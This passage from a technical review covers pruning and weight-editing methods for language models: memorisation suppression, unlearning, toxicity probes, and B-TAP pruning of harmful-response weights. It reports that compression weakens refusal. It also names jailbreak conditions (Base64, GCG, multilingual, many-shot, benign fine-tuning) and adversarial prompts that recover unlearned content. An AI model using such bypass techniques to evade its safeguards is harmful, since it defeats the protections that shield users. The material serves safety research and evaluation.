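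They multiplied each head's output by a gate, which is 1 if the head stays and 0 if it goes. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the gates, minimising

L = max(0, L_gated − L_original − log r) + λ Σ σ(α).

Each head has its own adjustable number α, which the function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is open when this value exceeds 0.5. L_gated and L_original are the losses on general text with and without the gates, and r limits how far L_gated may rise above L_original. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro set r to 1, which allows no increase in loss, and λ to 0.0001.

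As long as the gated model predicts the text as well as the original, the first term is zero and the second pushes all the gates towards closing. Once prediction gets worse, closing another gate raises the first term and lowers the second by at most 0.0001. A head should therefore stay if removing it raises the loss by 0.001, but can go if removing it raises the loss by only 0.00001. The gates train together, so whether a head is redundant depends on which other heads remain. If two heads have the same function, the method can remove one and keep the other.

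Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose one set of heads using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and another using LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. They did not pick either text for any connection with memorisation.

### How much recitation fell

They measured memorisation by k-extractability. A training sequence is k-extractable if the model, given the sequence's first k tokens, reproduces the next k exactly under greedy decoding. They tested 20,000 memorised sequences for each Pythia model and about 5,000 for GPT-2-XL. The table gives the results for k = 32.

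| Model | Text used to choose heads | Heads removed | Memorised sequences before | After removing redundant heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | WikiText | 729 (61%) | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| GPT-2-XL | LAMBADA | 558 (47%) | 5,540 | 1,133 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | WikiText | 396 (39%) | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-2.8B | LAMBADA | 249 (24%) | 20,000 | 6,995 | 7,326 |
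| Pythia-6.9B | WikiText | 374 (37%) | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LAMBADA | 244 (24%) | 20,000 | 7,222 | 7,503 |

With heads chosen on WikiText, the count for GPT-2-XL also fell from 5,590 to 315 at k = 16 and from 4,800 to 1,103 at k = 50.

These counts probably overstate how much the models forgot. A single wrong token among 32 removes a sequence from the count. If the pruned GPT-2-XL had a 92.6% chance of getting each token right, it would complete 32 in a row about 8.5% of the time, which matches its count of 473 sequences. Much of its output could therefore still be close to the training text. The test sets also contain only sequences that the original models recited, so the counts could fall but not rise.

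### A broken model also stops reciting

In GPT-2-XL, removing 729 random heads left 330 memorised sequences, while removing the 729 redundant heads left 473. Random pruning left fewer because it damaged the model's ability to predict English text in general, including its training data. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures this damage. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On WikiText, GPT-2-XL's perplexity rose from 10.08 to 146.82 with random heads removed and fell to 9.16 with redundant heads removed.

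The random counts for GPT-2-XL are identical in the two rows, and also at k = 16 and k = 50, although the number of removed heads differs, so one set is probably a copying error. The Pythia results better show how much the choice of heads matters. In ten of twelve comparisons (two models, two texts and three values of k), removing redundant heads left fewer memorised sequences than removing random ones, but the difference was usually less than a fifth. The choice of heads had a much larger effect on prediction. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 249 random heads cut accuracy on LAMBADA from 75% to 36%, while removing the 249 redundant ones left it at 75%.

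Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that which heads are removed matters as much as how many. This is true of the model's ability to predict text, but the number seems to matter more for memorisation. This suggests that removing almost any large group of heads disrupts exact recitation. Choosing redundant heads mainly preserves the model's other abilities.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also have some evidence that the effect is specific to memorised text. In Pythia-2.8B, pruning reduced the average gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised sequences, equivalent to the odds of the first token over the second falling from about 6,600:1 to 37:1. On other text the gap hardly changed, from 2.01 to 1.86. However, the original model was far more certain about the memorised sequences, so the gap had more room to shrink. A fairer comparison would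 use unmemorised text that is just as predictable, which they leave to future work.

They tested each pruned model only on a held-out part of the benchmark they had used to choose its heads. GPT-2-XL's improvement on WikiText may mean that the gates specialised it for Wikipedia articles, since choosing among so many combinations of heads is a form of training. Testing the WikiText version on LAMBADA would be an easy way to check. The pruning also suppresses the behaviour rather than erasing it. The heads' weights are still there, and sampling, longer prompts or deliberate attempts at extraction might recover text that greedy decoding does not.

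An earlier experiment also linked attention with memorisation, although its data are less reliable. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) zeroed the smallest weights in Pythia models. In the 12-billion-weight model, pruning 35% or 45% of the attention weights reduced the average share of memorised sequences from 2.2% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose from 7.42 to 10.79. Pruning the same fractions across all linear layers reduced memorisation only to 1.4%, but raised perplexity only to 8.20. However, they report two different memorisation rates for the unpruned 410-million-weight model, about 1.5% in the results for light pruning and 0.5% in those for heavier pruning, even though the pruning level cannot affect an unpruned model.

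### What disappears along with memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, also suppressed recitation using general text, and tested many more abilities afterwards. They wrote weight matrices as sums of simple components and used about 20 million tokens of general text to estimate the curvature of the loss along each one. Average curvature is high for components that many texts rely on and low for those that help to recite a single passage, because these matter a great deal for that passage but hardly at all for the others.

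The estimated curvature of each component is the product of two numbers, one from the inputs to the matrix and one from the gradients at its output. If the input numbers are 3 and 1 and the gradient numbers are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 20. Keeping 60% of the total would then mean keeping only the component with curvature 12. Merullo and colleagues used a 60% threshold on two feed-forward matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B.

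Merullo and colleagues' edit, which uses general text, cut exact recitation of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Only 8.8% of outputs were still at least three-quarters correct. On a separate set of historical quotations, the edit cut exact recitation to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, cut it to 6.0% on the training passages but only to 60.0% on the quotations. The edit using general text therefore worked more broadly, although Merullo and colleagues did use memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

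The edit raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84. The model's accuracy was 95 to 106% of the original on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86% on recalling facts without a source text and 66 to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic and rare facts apparently depend on some of the same low-curvature components as memorised passages, so removing them affects all three. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not test arithmetic or factual recall, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles could easily fail to show such a loss.

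### Refusal and truthfulness after compression

Compression usually makes chat models refuse less. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed 12.5 to 25% of the blocks (each an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer) from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They chose the blocks that least changed the direction of their input. Depending on the model, refusal of unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. But the models kept at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics and function calling, so many of the answers they did give may have been useless. Dhoka and colleagues did not assess whether those answers were harmful. They also scored the blocks on 126 examples from the tasks of interest, including refusals, so they did not rely on general text alone.

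Larger models show a similar decline. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) tested Probe Pruning, a compression method that uses general text and the current prompts to choose which columns of certain weight matrices to skip. Taking the original model's behaviour as correct, Llama-2-7B-chat wrongly accepted 29% of harmful prompts with 15% of the eligible columns removed and 31% with 30% removed (the paper's text gives 35%). For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the rates were 6% and 17%. Removing 30% at random reduced refusal even more, so a compression method can weaken refusal without targeting it.

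*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts responses to harmful requests into coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent text, to distinguish a real loss of refusal from garbled output. In the model it studied, safety behaviour changed sharply when the share of weights pruned with Wanda rose from 30% to 50%.

Truthfulness tends to fall as well. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Wanda in its usual form, which zeroes the weights that score *lowest* on general web text. Removing half the weights lowered the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, from 60.1% to 55.1% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 67.8% to 60.1% in Llama-2-13B-Chat. If the two rates in each pair are treated as independent, these drops are 2.0 and 3.3 standard errors. In the Llama-3.1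 model, accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, fell much further, from 82.5% to 60.5%, so the loss of truthfulness may be part of a general decline.

Pruning can also raise some scores. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, chose which feed-forward neurons to remove from Llama-3.2 models using only the range of each neuron's incoming weights. Removing 40% of these neurons from the 1-billion-weight model raised its instruction-following score from 10.4% to 15.2%, even though its factual knowledge declined. These were base models without chat training, and their initial scores were very low. Scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA also rose as knowledge fell, but Martra attributes this to the scoring method and does not claim that the models became more truthful.

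### One model becomes more biased and two do not

*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reports the clearest change in a model that still worked well. Rath and Maliakkal asked three chat models questions that the given information could not settle, such as which of two people from different social groups had done something. Each question had three possible answers, of which "unknown" was always correct and one of the others matched a stereotype. They pruned the models with Wanda, using general web text.

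| Model | Stereotyped answers: original | 50% of weights pruned | 70% pruned | Perplexity: original | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 4.37 | 4.52 | 7.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 8.94 | 13.10 | 67.71 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 4.44 | 5.66 | 19.40 |

Random guessing would give 33.3%. Mistral's 51.9% is well above that, and its perplexity had barely risen, so general damage is a poor explanation. Gemma's 33.2% at the 70% level is about the same as guessing, and its perplexity had risen more than sevenfold. Removing half the weights at random also brought all three models close to 33%, with perplexities near or above 100,000.

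Rath and Maliakkal also report that, at the 70% level, 48 to 59% of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer began to do so. They asked each question five times and counted it if even one answer was stereotyped. A model that guessed at random each time would reach 87%, and one that guessed once and repeated its answer would reach 33%. The reported figures fall between these two, so they could come from guessing.

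### Little control over which behaviour changes

Users of these methods, like users of Gate-Norm, cannot choose which behaviour is removed. The same method at the same pruning fraction nearly doubled stereotyped answers in Mistral and left them unchanged in Gemma, and users could not have predicted this from the procedure. They can find out only by testing the pruned model, and each test needs examples of the behaviour in question.

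The choice of text has so far given little control over which behaviours change. WikiText and LAMBADA led to different sets of redundant heads, but removing either set suppressed memorisation. When Fu and colleagues replaced half of their web text with task-specific data, in the form of expanded answers from TruthfulQA, truthful answers rose by only about one percentage point compared with web text alone. Changing the pruning objective may have more effect, but it can also affect behaviours other than the intended one. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a term for social bias to a standard compression method, and in three model families the resulting models also gave fewer unsafe responses than models compressed without the term.

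## Choosing weights by gradient or probe direction

Labelled examples give an editor control over the target behaviour, which general text does not. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 use such examples to find a direction. Two check whether the gradients for two kinds of example point the same way, and the third checks whether a row of weights points towards or away from the behaviour. All three then shift the chosen weights instead of zeroing them.

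### What the angle between two gradients predicts

The cosine of two lists of numbers measures how closely their directions agree. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

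Suppose an editor wants a model to forget one person's face. The forget loss measures the model's errors on pictures of that person, and the keep loss measures its errors on other pictures. Two layers, each with two weights, have the same forget gradient, (3, 4), but different keep gradients. In either layer, adding 0.01 times the forget gradient, a step of (0.03, 0.04), raises the forget loss.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
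|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Keep gradient | (4, −3) | (4, 3) |
| Cosine | (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 | (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 |
| Estimated rise in forget loss | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimated rise in keep loss | 0 | 0.24 |

To first order, the keep loss rises by the step length times the keep gradient's length times the cosine of the angle between the step and that gradient. The editor should therefore change layer A, where the same amount of forgetting causes no first-order rise in the keep loss.

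Like the removal score, this estimate ignores curvature. If the keep loss in layer A has a curvature of 8 along the step, a step of length 0.05 raises it by ½ × 8 × 0.05², or 0.01. A step ten times as long raises the forget loss by an estimated 2.5, which is ten times as much, but it raises the keep loss by 1, which is a hundred times as much.

Like any preservation set, the keep set protects only the behaviour it contains. If it contains no handwriting and the loss on handwriting has a gradient of (4, 3) in layer A, the small step raises that loss by 0.24 even though the cosine is 0. Averaging can hide damage even within the keep set. If half the examples have a gradient of (8, 0) and half have (0, −6), the average is still (4, −3), but the step raises the loss on the first half by 0.24 and lowers it on the second half by the same amount.

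### Where "he" and "she" disagree

In *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023) used cosines to reduce stereotypes about gender and occupation in BERT and similar small models, which predict a hidden word from the words around it. Their method, partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU), needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the social group they mention. They used 240 pairs, such as one about a professor who missed a talk because "he" or "she" was preparing a keynote. Nothing else in the sentence indicates gender, so any preference for one pronoun comes from the model.

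PCGU has four steps:

1. Hide the pronoun, then compute the gradient of the probability of "he" and the gradient of the probability of "she".
2. Split the weight matrices into vectors. One version uses rows, and the other uses columns, each of which contains the weights that multiply one input coordinate. BERT has about 88,000 of these rows or 114,000 of these columns.
3. Compute cos(∇ᵢ p(he), ∇ᵢ p(she)) for each vector i, and select the k vectors with the lowest values.
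4. Change only those vectors, by θᵢ ← θᵢ − α∇ᵢ p(a), where α is the step size and a is the pronoun that news text uses more often for that occupation.

If the two gradients for a weight vector point in opposite directions, changing the vector to make "he" less likely makes "she" more likely. If they point the same way, the weights probably help to predict any pronoun in that position, so the same change would make both less likely. Yu and colleagues repeated the steps on batches of 64 pairs for up to 60 updates, so PCGU is a short fine-tuning run restricted to selected vectors.

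They tested the models on StereoSet, using two scores. The first is how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to an anti-stereotypical one, ideally 50% of the time. The second is how often it prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one, ideally 100% of the time.

| Model | Vectors changed | Prefers the stereotype | Prefers the meaningful sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | None | 56.9% | 87.3% |
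| | 3,000 columns | 53.4% | 83.7% |
| | All | 51.3% | 59.6% |
| RoBERTa | None | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| | 22,000 columns | 57.0% | 83.9% |
| | All | 54.2% | 68.3% |

In BERT, changing under 3% of the columns reduced stereotyping almost two-thirds as much as changing all of them did, with about an eighth of the loss in language ability. But changing every column is an easy baseline to beat. A better one would change 3,000 random columns by the same total amount, but the published table doesn't include it. Yu and colleagues mention only briefly, without figures, that choosing single weights at random worked much like changing all of them. On CrowS-Pairs, a second test of stereotyping, PCGU lowered the score only from 55.1% to 54.8% in BERT and from 59.3% to 58.4% in RoBERTa.

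The gradients for "he" and "she" should oppose each other in any weights that help the model choose between the pronouns, including weights it needs when a sentence makes the person's gender clear. The cosine therefore probably identifies weights relevant to gender, and the information about stereotypes comes from the news statistics in step 4. Consistent with this, when Yu and colleagues used the model's own preference to choose which pronoun to make less likely, both scores stayed close to the original model's.

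### One layer and one step

Single Layer Unlearning Gradient (SLUG) uses the cosine, as in the worked example, to find where in the model forgetting does little harm. Cai, Tan and Asif (2024) developed it in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* for models that connect images with text. The simplest of these, CLIP, turns pictures and captions into vectors and gives a picture a vector close to its caption's. To make CLIP forget a celebrity, the researchers collected 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures of that person as a forget set and about 7,900 other captioned pictures as a keep set. The forget loss is 1 minus the cosine between a picture's vector and its caption's vector, averaged over the forget set.

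For each layer l, which here means one weight matrix, SLUG computes

importance(l) = ‖∇L_forget‖ / ‖θ_l‖

alignment(l) = cos(∇L_forget, ∇L_keep),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list, θ_l contains the layer's weights and the gradients cover only those weights. A layer stays on the shortlist unless another layer has both higher importance and lower alignment. For example, a layer with importance 0.4 and alignment 0.2 drops out if another has 0.5 and 0.1. A third with 0.9 and 0.3 would stay, because it has the highest importance.

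SLUG then tries ten step sizes on each shortlisted layer and measures the results on a small validation set. It selects the layer and step size that give the lowest accuracy on the forgotten person, and breaks ties by accuracy on everything else. It computes the gradients only once, so each trial just involves changing the step size and testing the result.

As with MetaEdit's pruning formula, the printed sign is doubtful. The update is θ_l − λ∇L_forget with a positive step size λ, which would lower the forget loss and strengthen the link between the person's pictures and captions, but the paper's overall objective calls for raising that loss. The sign also affects which layers are safe to edit. If the step raises the forget loss, a cosine of −1 is better than 0 because the keep loss falls. If the step lowers the forget loss, a cosine of −1 predicts the most damage.

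In CLIP, SLUG reduced accuracy on the target person from 73.1% to zero. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, hardly changed, and accuracy on a collection of celebrity faces fell by 3 percentage points. Cai and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing what to change, all with a single gradient computation. Each method in the table reduced accuracy on the target to zero.

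| What the step changes | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| The layer with the highest importance | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| The layer with the lowest alignment | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| A random layer | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| All layers | 59.7% | 53.7% |
| The layer chosen by SLUG | 60.0% | 58.3% |

Choosing layers by low alignment alone was no better than chance. Curvature is a plausible explanation, because a layer with a low cosine can also have a tiny forget gradient, so it needs a longer step. If layer A's forget gradient were (0.3, 0.4), raising the forget loss by 0.25 would take a step of length 0.5, and curvature would raise the keep loss by 1. Also requiring high importance favours layers where a short step is enough.

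However, SLUG had another advantage over the single-criterion choices, because it tested every shortlisted layer and kept the best, while each of the others appears to have used only one layer. Cai and colleagues could separate the effect of SLUG's criteria from the effect of testing several layers by testing an equal number of random layers and keeping the best of those. The validation images also came from the test set, though they made up only 5% of it. Changing all layers preserved ImageNet accuracy almost as well as changing one, so the clearest benefit of choosing one layer is the 4.6 points of accuracy on celebrities, the images most similar to the target.

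### Results on image generators and vision-language models

Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so Cai and colleagues applied SLUG to that encoder. They used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing one of 60 artistic styles or one of 20 objects at a time, with 400 example images per style and 1,200 per object. The table compares SLUG with ESD and with SalUn, which fine-tunes weights that have large gradients, throughout the network.

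| Measure | SLUG | SalUn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in removing a style | 86.3% | 86.3% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy on other styles | 84.6% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Success in removing an object | 75.4% | 86.9% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy on other objects | 77.5% | 96.4% | 55.8% |
| Time per removal | 39 seconds | 667 seconds | 6,163 seconds |

SalUn matched or beat SLUG on all four accuracy measures, so SLUG's advantage here is speed. The speed comparison is approximate because Cai and colleagues measured SLUG's time on their own hardware, while the other methods' times come from the benchmark.

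SLUG also left much of the removed content recoverable. In separate tests, the edited model produced nudity for 17% of prompts and churches for 4%. Prompts optimised to recover this content raised the rates to 90% and 80%, compared with 76% and 60% for ESD. UCE and ESD-x, which also change only how the model processes the prompt, had the same weakness.

After Cai and colleagues removed "avocado chair", the model also had trouble drawing avocados and chairs, even though they used a keep set of general web images. They suggest that the model treats an avocado chair as a combination of the two. To preserve both, an editor would probably have to add many pictures of avocados and chairs to the keep set.

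Cai and colleagues changed one layer of the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that answers questions about pictures. They removed each of ten celebrities separately, and the model's accuracy at naming the target fell on average from 99.5% to 2.8%. Its score on MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, fell only from 63.0% to 60.0%, but its score on the perception part of another test, MME, fell by an eighth. They did not try SLUG on text-only models.

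### A probe for toxicity

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a token. The probe averages these lists over all the tokens in a text, multiplies each coordinate of the average by a weight, and adds up the results, so that a high total indicates, say, toxic text. The probe's weights form a direction W along which toxic and harmless texts differ.

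*Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained such a probe on online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Using hidden states from LLaMA2-7B, the probe classified 89.8% of test comments correctly. Training took only half an hour on one graphics processor because it leaves the model's own weights fixed and needs no gradients through the model.

The probe then serves to select rows in the gate matrices of the feed-forward layers, where each row controls how active one neuron becomes. Model Surgery ranks all 352,256 of these rows by their cosine with W and selects the 16,384 with the most *negative* values. It changes each selected row v by

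v ← v + αW,

with α set to 1.08 for toxicity. The edit changes about 67 million weights, or 1% of the model.

Wang and colleagues reason that neurons that are normally inactive in toxic contexts push the output away from toxicity, so adding the toxic direction to their incoming weights should reduce toxicity by activating them in those contexts. Suppose the toxic direction W is (1, 0) and a neuron's row of incoming weights is (−0.6, 0.8). For a toxic hidden state of (2, 0.5), the row gives −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8, so the neuron stays almost inactive. With α = 1, the row becomes (0.4, 0.8) and gives 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which activates the neuron. For a neutral hidden state of (0, 1), the row gives 0.8 both before and after the edit. However, the method selects neurons using only their incoming weights, so it does not check what they add to the output.

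The example also shows why other abilities might survive. The edit changes a neuron's input by α times the product of W and the hidden state, so it has no direct effect on hidden states at right angles to W. Wang and colleagues found that the probe was almost at right angles to the average hidden states for mathematics and other standard tests. This evidence has the same weakness as a keep set. A question about the history of racist propaganda, for instance, could produce a hidden state well aligned with W even though the right answer is harmless.

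They measured toxicity with two sets of prompts and general ability with the average score on four standard tests. The comparisons include two random controls, one that changes the rows and one that changes the direction.

| Edit to LLaMA2-7B | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 51.4% | 35.9 |
| Probe added to the selected rows | 39.9% | 5.2% | 34.9 |
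| Probe added to random rows | 74.5% | 15.0% | 34.7 |
| Random direction added to the selected rows | 76.9% | 41.2% | 35.1 |
| Probe subtracted from the rows most aligned with it | 79.9% | 34.8% | 35.1 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, adding the probe to random rows achieved 79% of the full reduction, so most of the effect came from the direction and not from the choice of rows. On ToxiGen, random rows achieved only 12%, so the choice of rows mattered much more.

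The method transferred well to Mistral-7B, where the two toxicity rates fell from 83.1% to 32.5% and from 46.9% to 7.7%. In LLaMA2-70B, the ToxiGen rate only fell from 84.2% to 67.7%. Some of the reduction may also reflect a loss of coherence in toxic contexts, which the ability tests would not detect. In one of Wang and colleagues' samples, the edited model follows a series of insults about Chinese people with a remark about getting into a car and reaching China in ten minutes.

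They also tested opposite targets, which helps check whether the direction carries real information. One edit raised the share of positive replies to negative messages from 36.4% to 54.8%, and another raised the share of negative replies from 63.7% to 77.6%. The second edit reduced general ability more, from 35.9 to 32.4.

MetaEdit's inner-product rule also compares each row with a direction, but it uses a separate piece of the gradient for each row, while Model Surgery uses the same probe for every row. Model Surgery takes this probe from the last layer and applies it throughout the network, assuming that directions keep roughly the same meaning from layer to layer. That seems reasonable for the second half of the network, since a probe from layer 16 of 32 worked about as well as the last-layer probe. A probe from layer 1 reduced toxicity much less and lowered general ability to 28.8.

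### Using a ratio instead of an angle

Later work has questioned how well such methods find the right weights. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, attribute both incomplete forgetting and damage to other knowledge to poor selection. They propose a score for each single weight in a language model:

score = |g_forget| / (|g_keep| + ε),

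where g_forget and g_keep are the weight's gradients for the two losses. The small constant ε, set to the 5th percentile of the keep gradients' sizes, prevents division by a number close to zero. Their method, GRIN, adds random noise to the highest-scoring weights and then fine-tunes only those. The noise is meant to help because a model already trained on both sets of data tends to have small gradients, which slow down forgetting.

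They criticise an earlier first-order method for treating weights independently, but their own score also considers one weight at a time. In the worked example, the weights score 3/4 and 4/3 in both layer A and layer B if ε is negligible. The ratio can't distinguish the harmless layer from the harmful one because it discards the signs that make the two effects cancel in layer A.

The ratio ignores cancellation between weights, which can also be an advantage. Changing layer A is safe only if its two weights change in the right proportion, and only for examples whose gradients resemble the average. A weight with a forget gradient of 4 and a keep gradient of 0.1 scores about 40, and changing it does little harm to first order even if no other weight compensates. This makes the ratio closer to set-difference selection, which also protects individual weights. But like the cosine, the ratio depends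 on gradients taken before the edit and on what the keep set contains, so large steps and behaviours missing from the keep set can make either score equally misleading.

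## Pruning the weights behind harmful responses

B-TAP uses several hundred harmful responses and several hundred ordinary ones to find individual weights to set to zero. Orgad and colleagues used it to remove about 0.0005% of the weights in three chat models. Harmful responses fell sharply, and general ability fell by a few points. MetaEdit's refusal experiment also concerned harmful requests but used no examples, so comparing it with B-TAP is a natural way to judge what examples add.

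### How B-TAP selects weights

The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose names give their sizes in billions of weights. For each model, the procedure has three steps:

1. Take 412 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and have a version of the model that no longer refuses answer them. These answers are the target examples.
2. Take 412 instructions with answers from Alpaca, a general collection, after filtering out safety-related prompts. These are the preservation set.
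3. Score the weights by w × g on both sets, then apply set-difference selection, with the top fraction q as the target list and the top fraction p as the preservation list.

Orgad and colleagues confirmed experimentally that signed scores for the target and unsigned scores for preservation gave the best trade-off. Weights with a positive w × g work against harmful responses, and removing them made the models more harmful, as the formula predicts. MetaEdit lacks this reverse-sign check.

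Scores were also much more useful when the examples did not contain the special markers that separate turns in a chat. Orgad and colleagues suspect that these markers raise the scores of weights that process the format.

To choose p and q, they tried many pairs of values on another 100 AdvBench requests. Among the pairs that brought harmfulness below a fixed threshold, they kept the one with the best accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. B-TAP therefore uses task-specific data for both scoring and tuning.

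The target lists contained 0.004% of the weights in Llama, 0.001% in Qwen-14B and 0.0007% in Qwen-32B, and the preservation lists were 10 to 18 times as long. B-TAP removed about 0.0005% of the weights, or 40,000 in a model with 8 billion. For Llama, this would mean that most weights on the target list were also on the preservation list. Many of the weights that contribute most to harmful responses may therefore also be needed for ordinary answers, and B-TAP leaves those in place.

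### How far harmful responses fell

Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so testing whether they can still answer them requires bypassing refusal. Orgad and colleagues used a milder condition, in which the models still refused some requests, and a stronger one designed to eliminate refusal. They scored responses from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a classifier that measures both willingness to answer and how specific and relevant the information is, so a vague answer scores low even if it is not a refusal.

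The table gives average scores in the harder condition. The validation requests, like the target examples, come from AdvBench. The new requests are 150 prompts from another collection, HEx-PHI, and cover adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations.

| Model | Validation requests, original | Validation requests, pruned | New requests, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
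| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

Pruning cut Llama's score on the new requests by about half, from 0.67, but cut its score on the validation requests by 82%. The original Qwen models probably scored about 0.7 on the new requests, since they still scored 0.70 and 0.73 after only the selected weights in the first half of their layers were removed. If so, pruning cut Qwen-32B's score by only about a third. The settings of p and q may differ slightly between the columns, but the gap is large enough to suggest that B-TAP works best on requests similar to its examples.

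Orgad and colleagues also tested five other conditions that can bypass refusal. The table gives the scores before and after pruning, and a dash marks a condition that did not work on the original model.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| GCG | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
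| Multilingual | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Many-shot | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Most of the reductions exceed 75%, but the original scores were lower than in the harder condition. The weakest results are for Qwen-32B after benign fine-tuning and for Llama in the many-shot condition. In one intermediate version of the many-shot test, the pruned Llama scored 0.245 and the original 0.218, a difference within noise.

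Some low-scoring responses were refusals, some were useless answers and some were broken text. In the milder condition, pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on validation requests from 35% to 59%. Some other responses repeated a letter or phrase over and over. Qwen-14B's coherence, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on harmful requests but only from 0.94 to 0.93 on trivia questions. Llama's coherence on harmful requests hardly changed. Part of the effect in Qwen-14B is therefore a loss of fluency, mainly on harmful topics.

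### What pruning cost

Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen-14B. Average accuracy on several other standard tests fell by 5 points in Llama and 4 in Qwen-14B. These losses are modest, but not negligible given how few weights were removed.

Standard tests can miss damage close to the target, so Orgad and colleagues also tested the pruned models on harmless questions about money. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so pruning is likely to affect ordinary financial advice too. Llama's refusal rate on the harmless questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models refused at most 1.4% of them after pruning, but Qwen-14B began 73.0% of its answers with an apology and Qwen-32B began 45.9% that way, up from zero for both.

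Llama's 70.1% over-refusal rate shows that a model can become nearly unusable for a whole subject while its average over standard tests still looks good. The researchers chose this subject for its sensitivity, so the figure can't be taken as Llama's general rate of over-refusal.

### Is there one mechanism for harm?

Orgad and colleagues argue that different kinds of harmful response depend on a shared set of weights. To test this, they sorted the AdvBench requests by type of harm, used one type to choose which weights to prune, and tested the pruned model on another. They excluded requests that belonged to both types, such as one for malware that steals personal data. In all three models, pruning for any one type substantially reduced harmful responses of the other types. For example, pruning the weights found with malware requests also reduced hate speech. The weights selected for different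 harms also overlapped more with each other than with those selected for trivia questions.

The shared weights may support answers on any subject close to those the model refuses, rather than represent harm as such, because all the target examples are compliant answers to requests that the model has learned to refuse. Llama's response to financial questions fits this interpretation. A stronger test would fill the preservation set with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If pruning still reduced harmful responses but preserved answers to the harmless requests, that would suggest the weights are more specific to harm.

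Two controls tested whether the exact choice of weights mattered. The first removed random weights similar in size to the selected ones, with the same number taken from each weight matrix. Across three random draws, neither harmfulness nor general ability changed. This rules out the number and size of the weights as the explanation, but the control is weak because removing a random 0.0005% of a large model's weights barely changes any behaviour.

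The second, more demanding control kept the top fraction q of weights and removed the next fraction q in the ranking. This also reduced harmful responses, but less than removing the top weights did. The difference was modest in Llama and large in both Qwen models, and it grew in the harder condition. In Llama, removing the next-ranked weights also damaged instruction-following more. The ranking is therefore informative, but weights below B-TAP's cutoff also contribute to the ability to write harmful responses.

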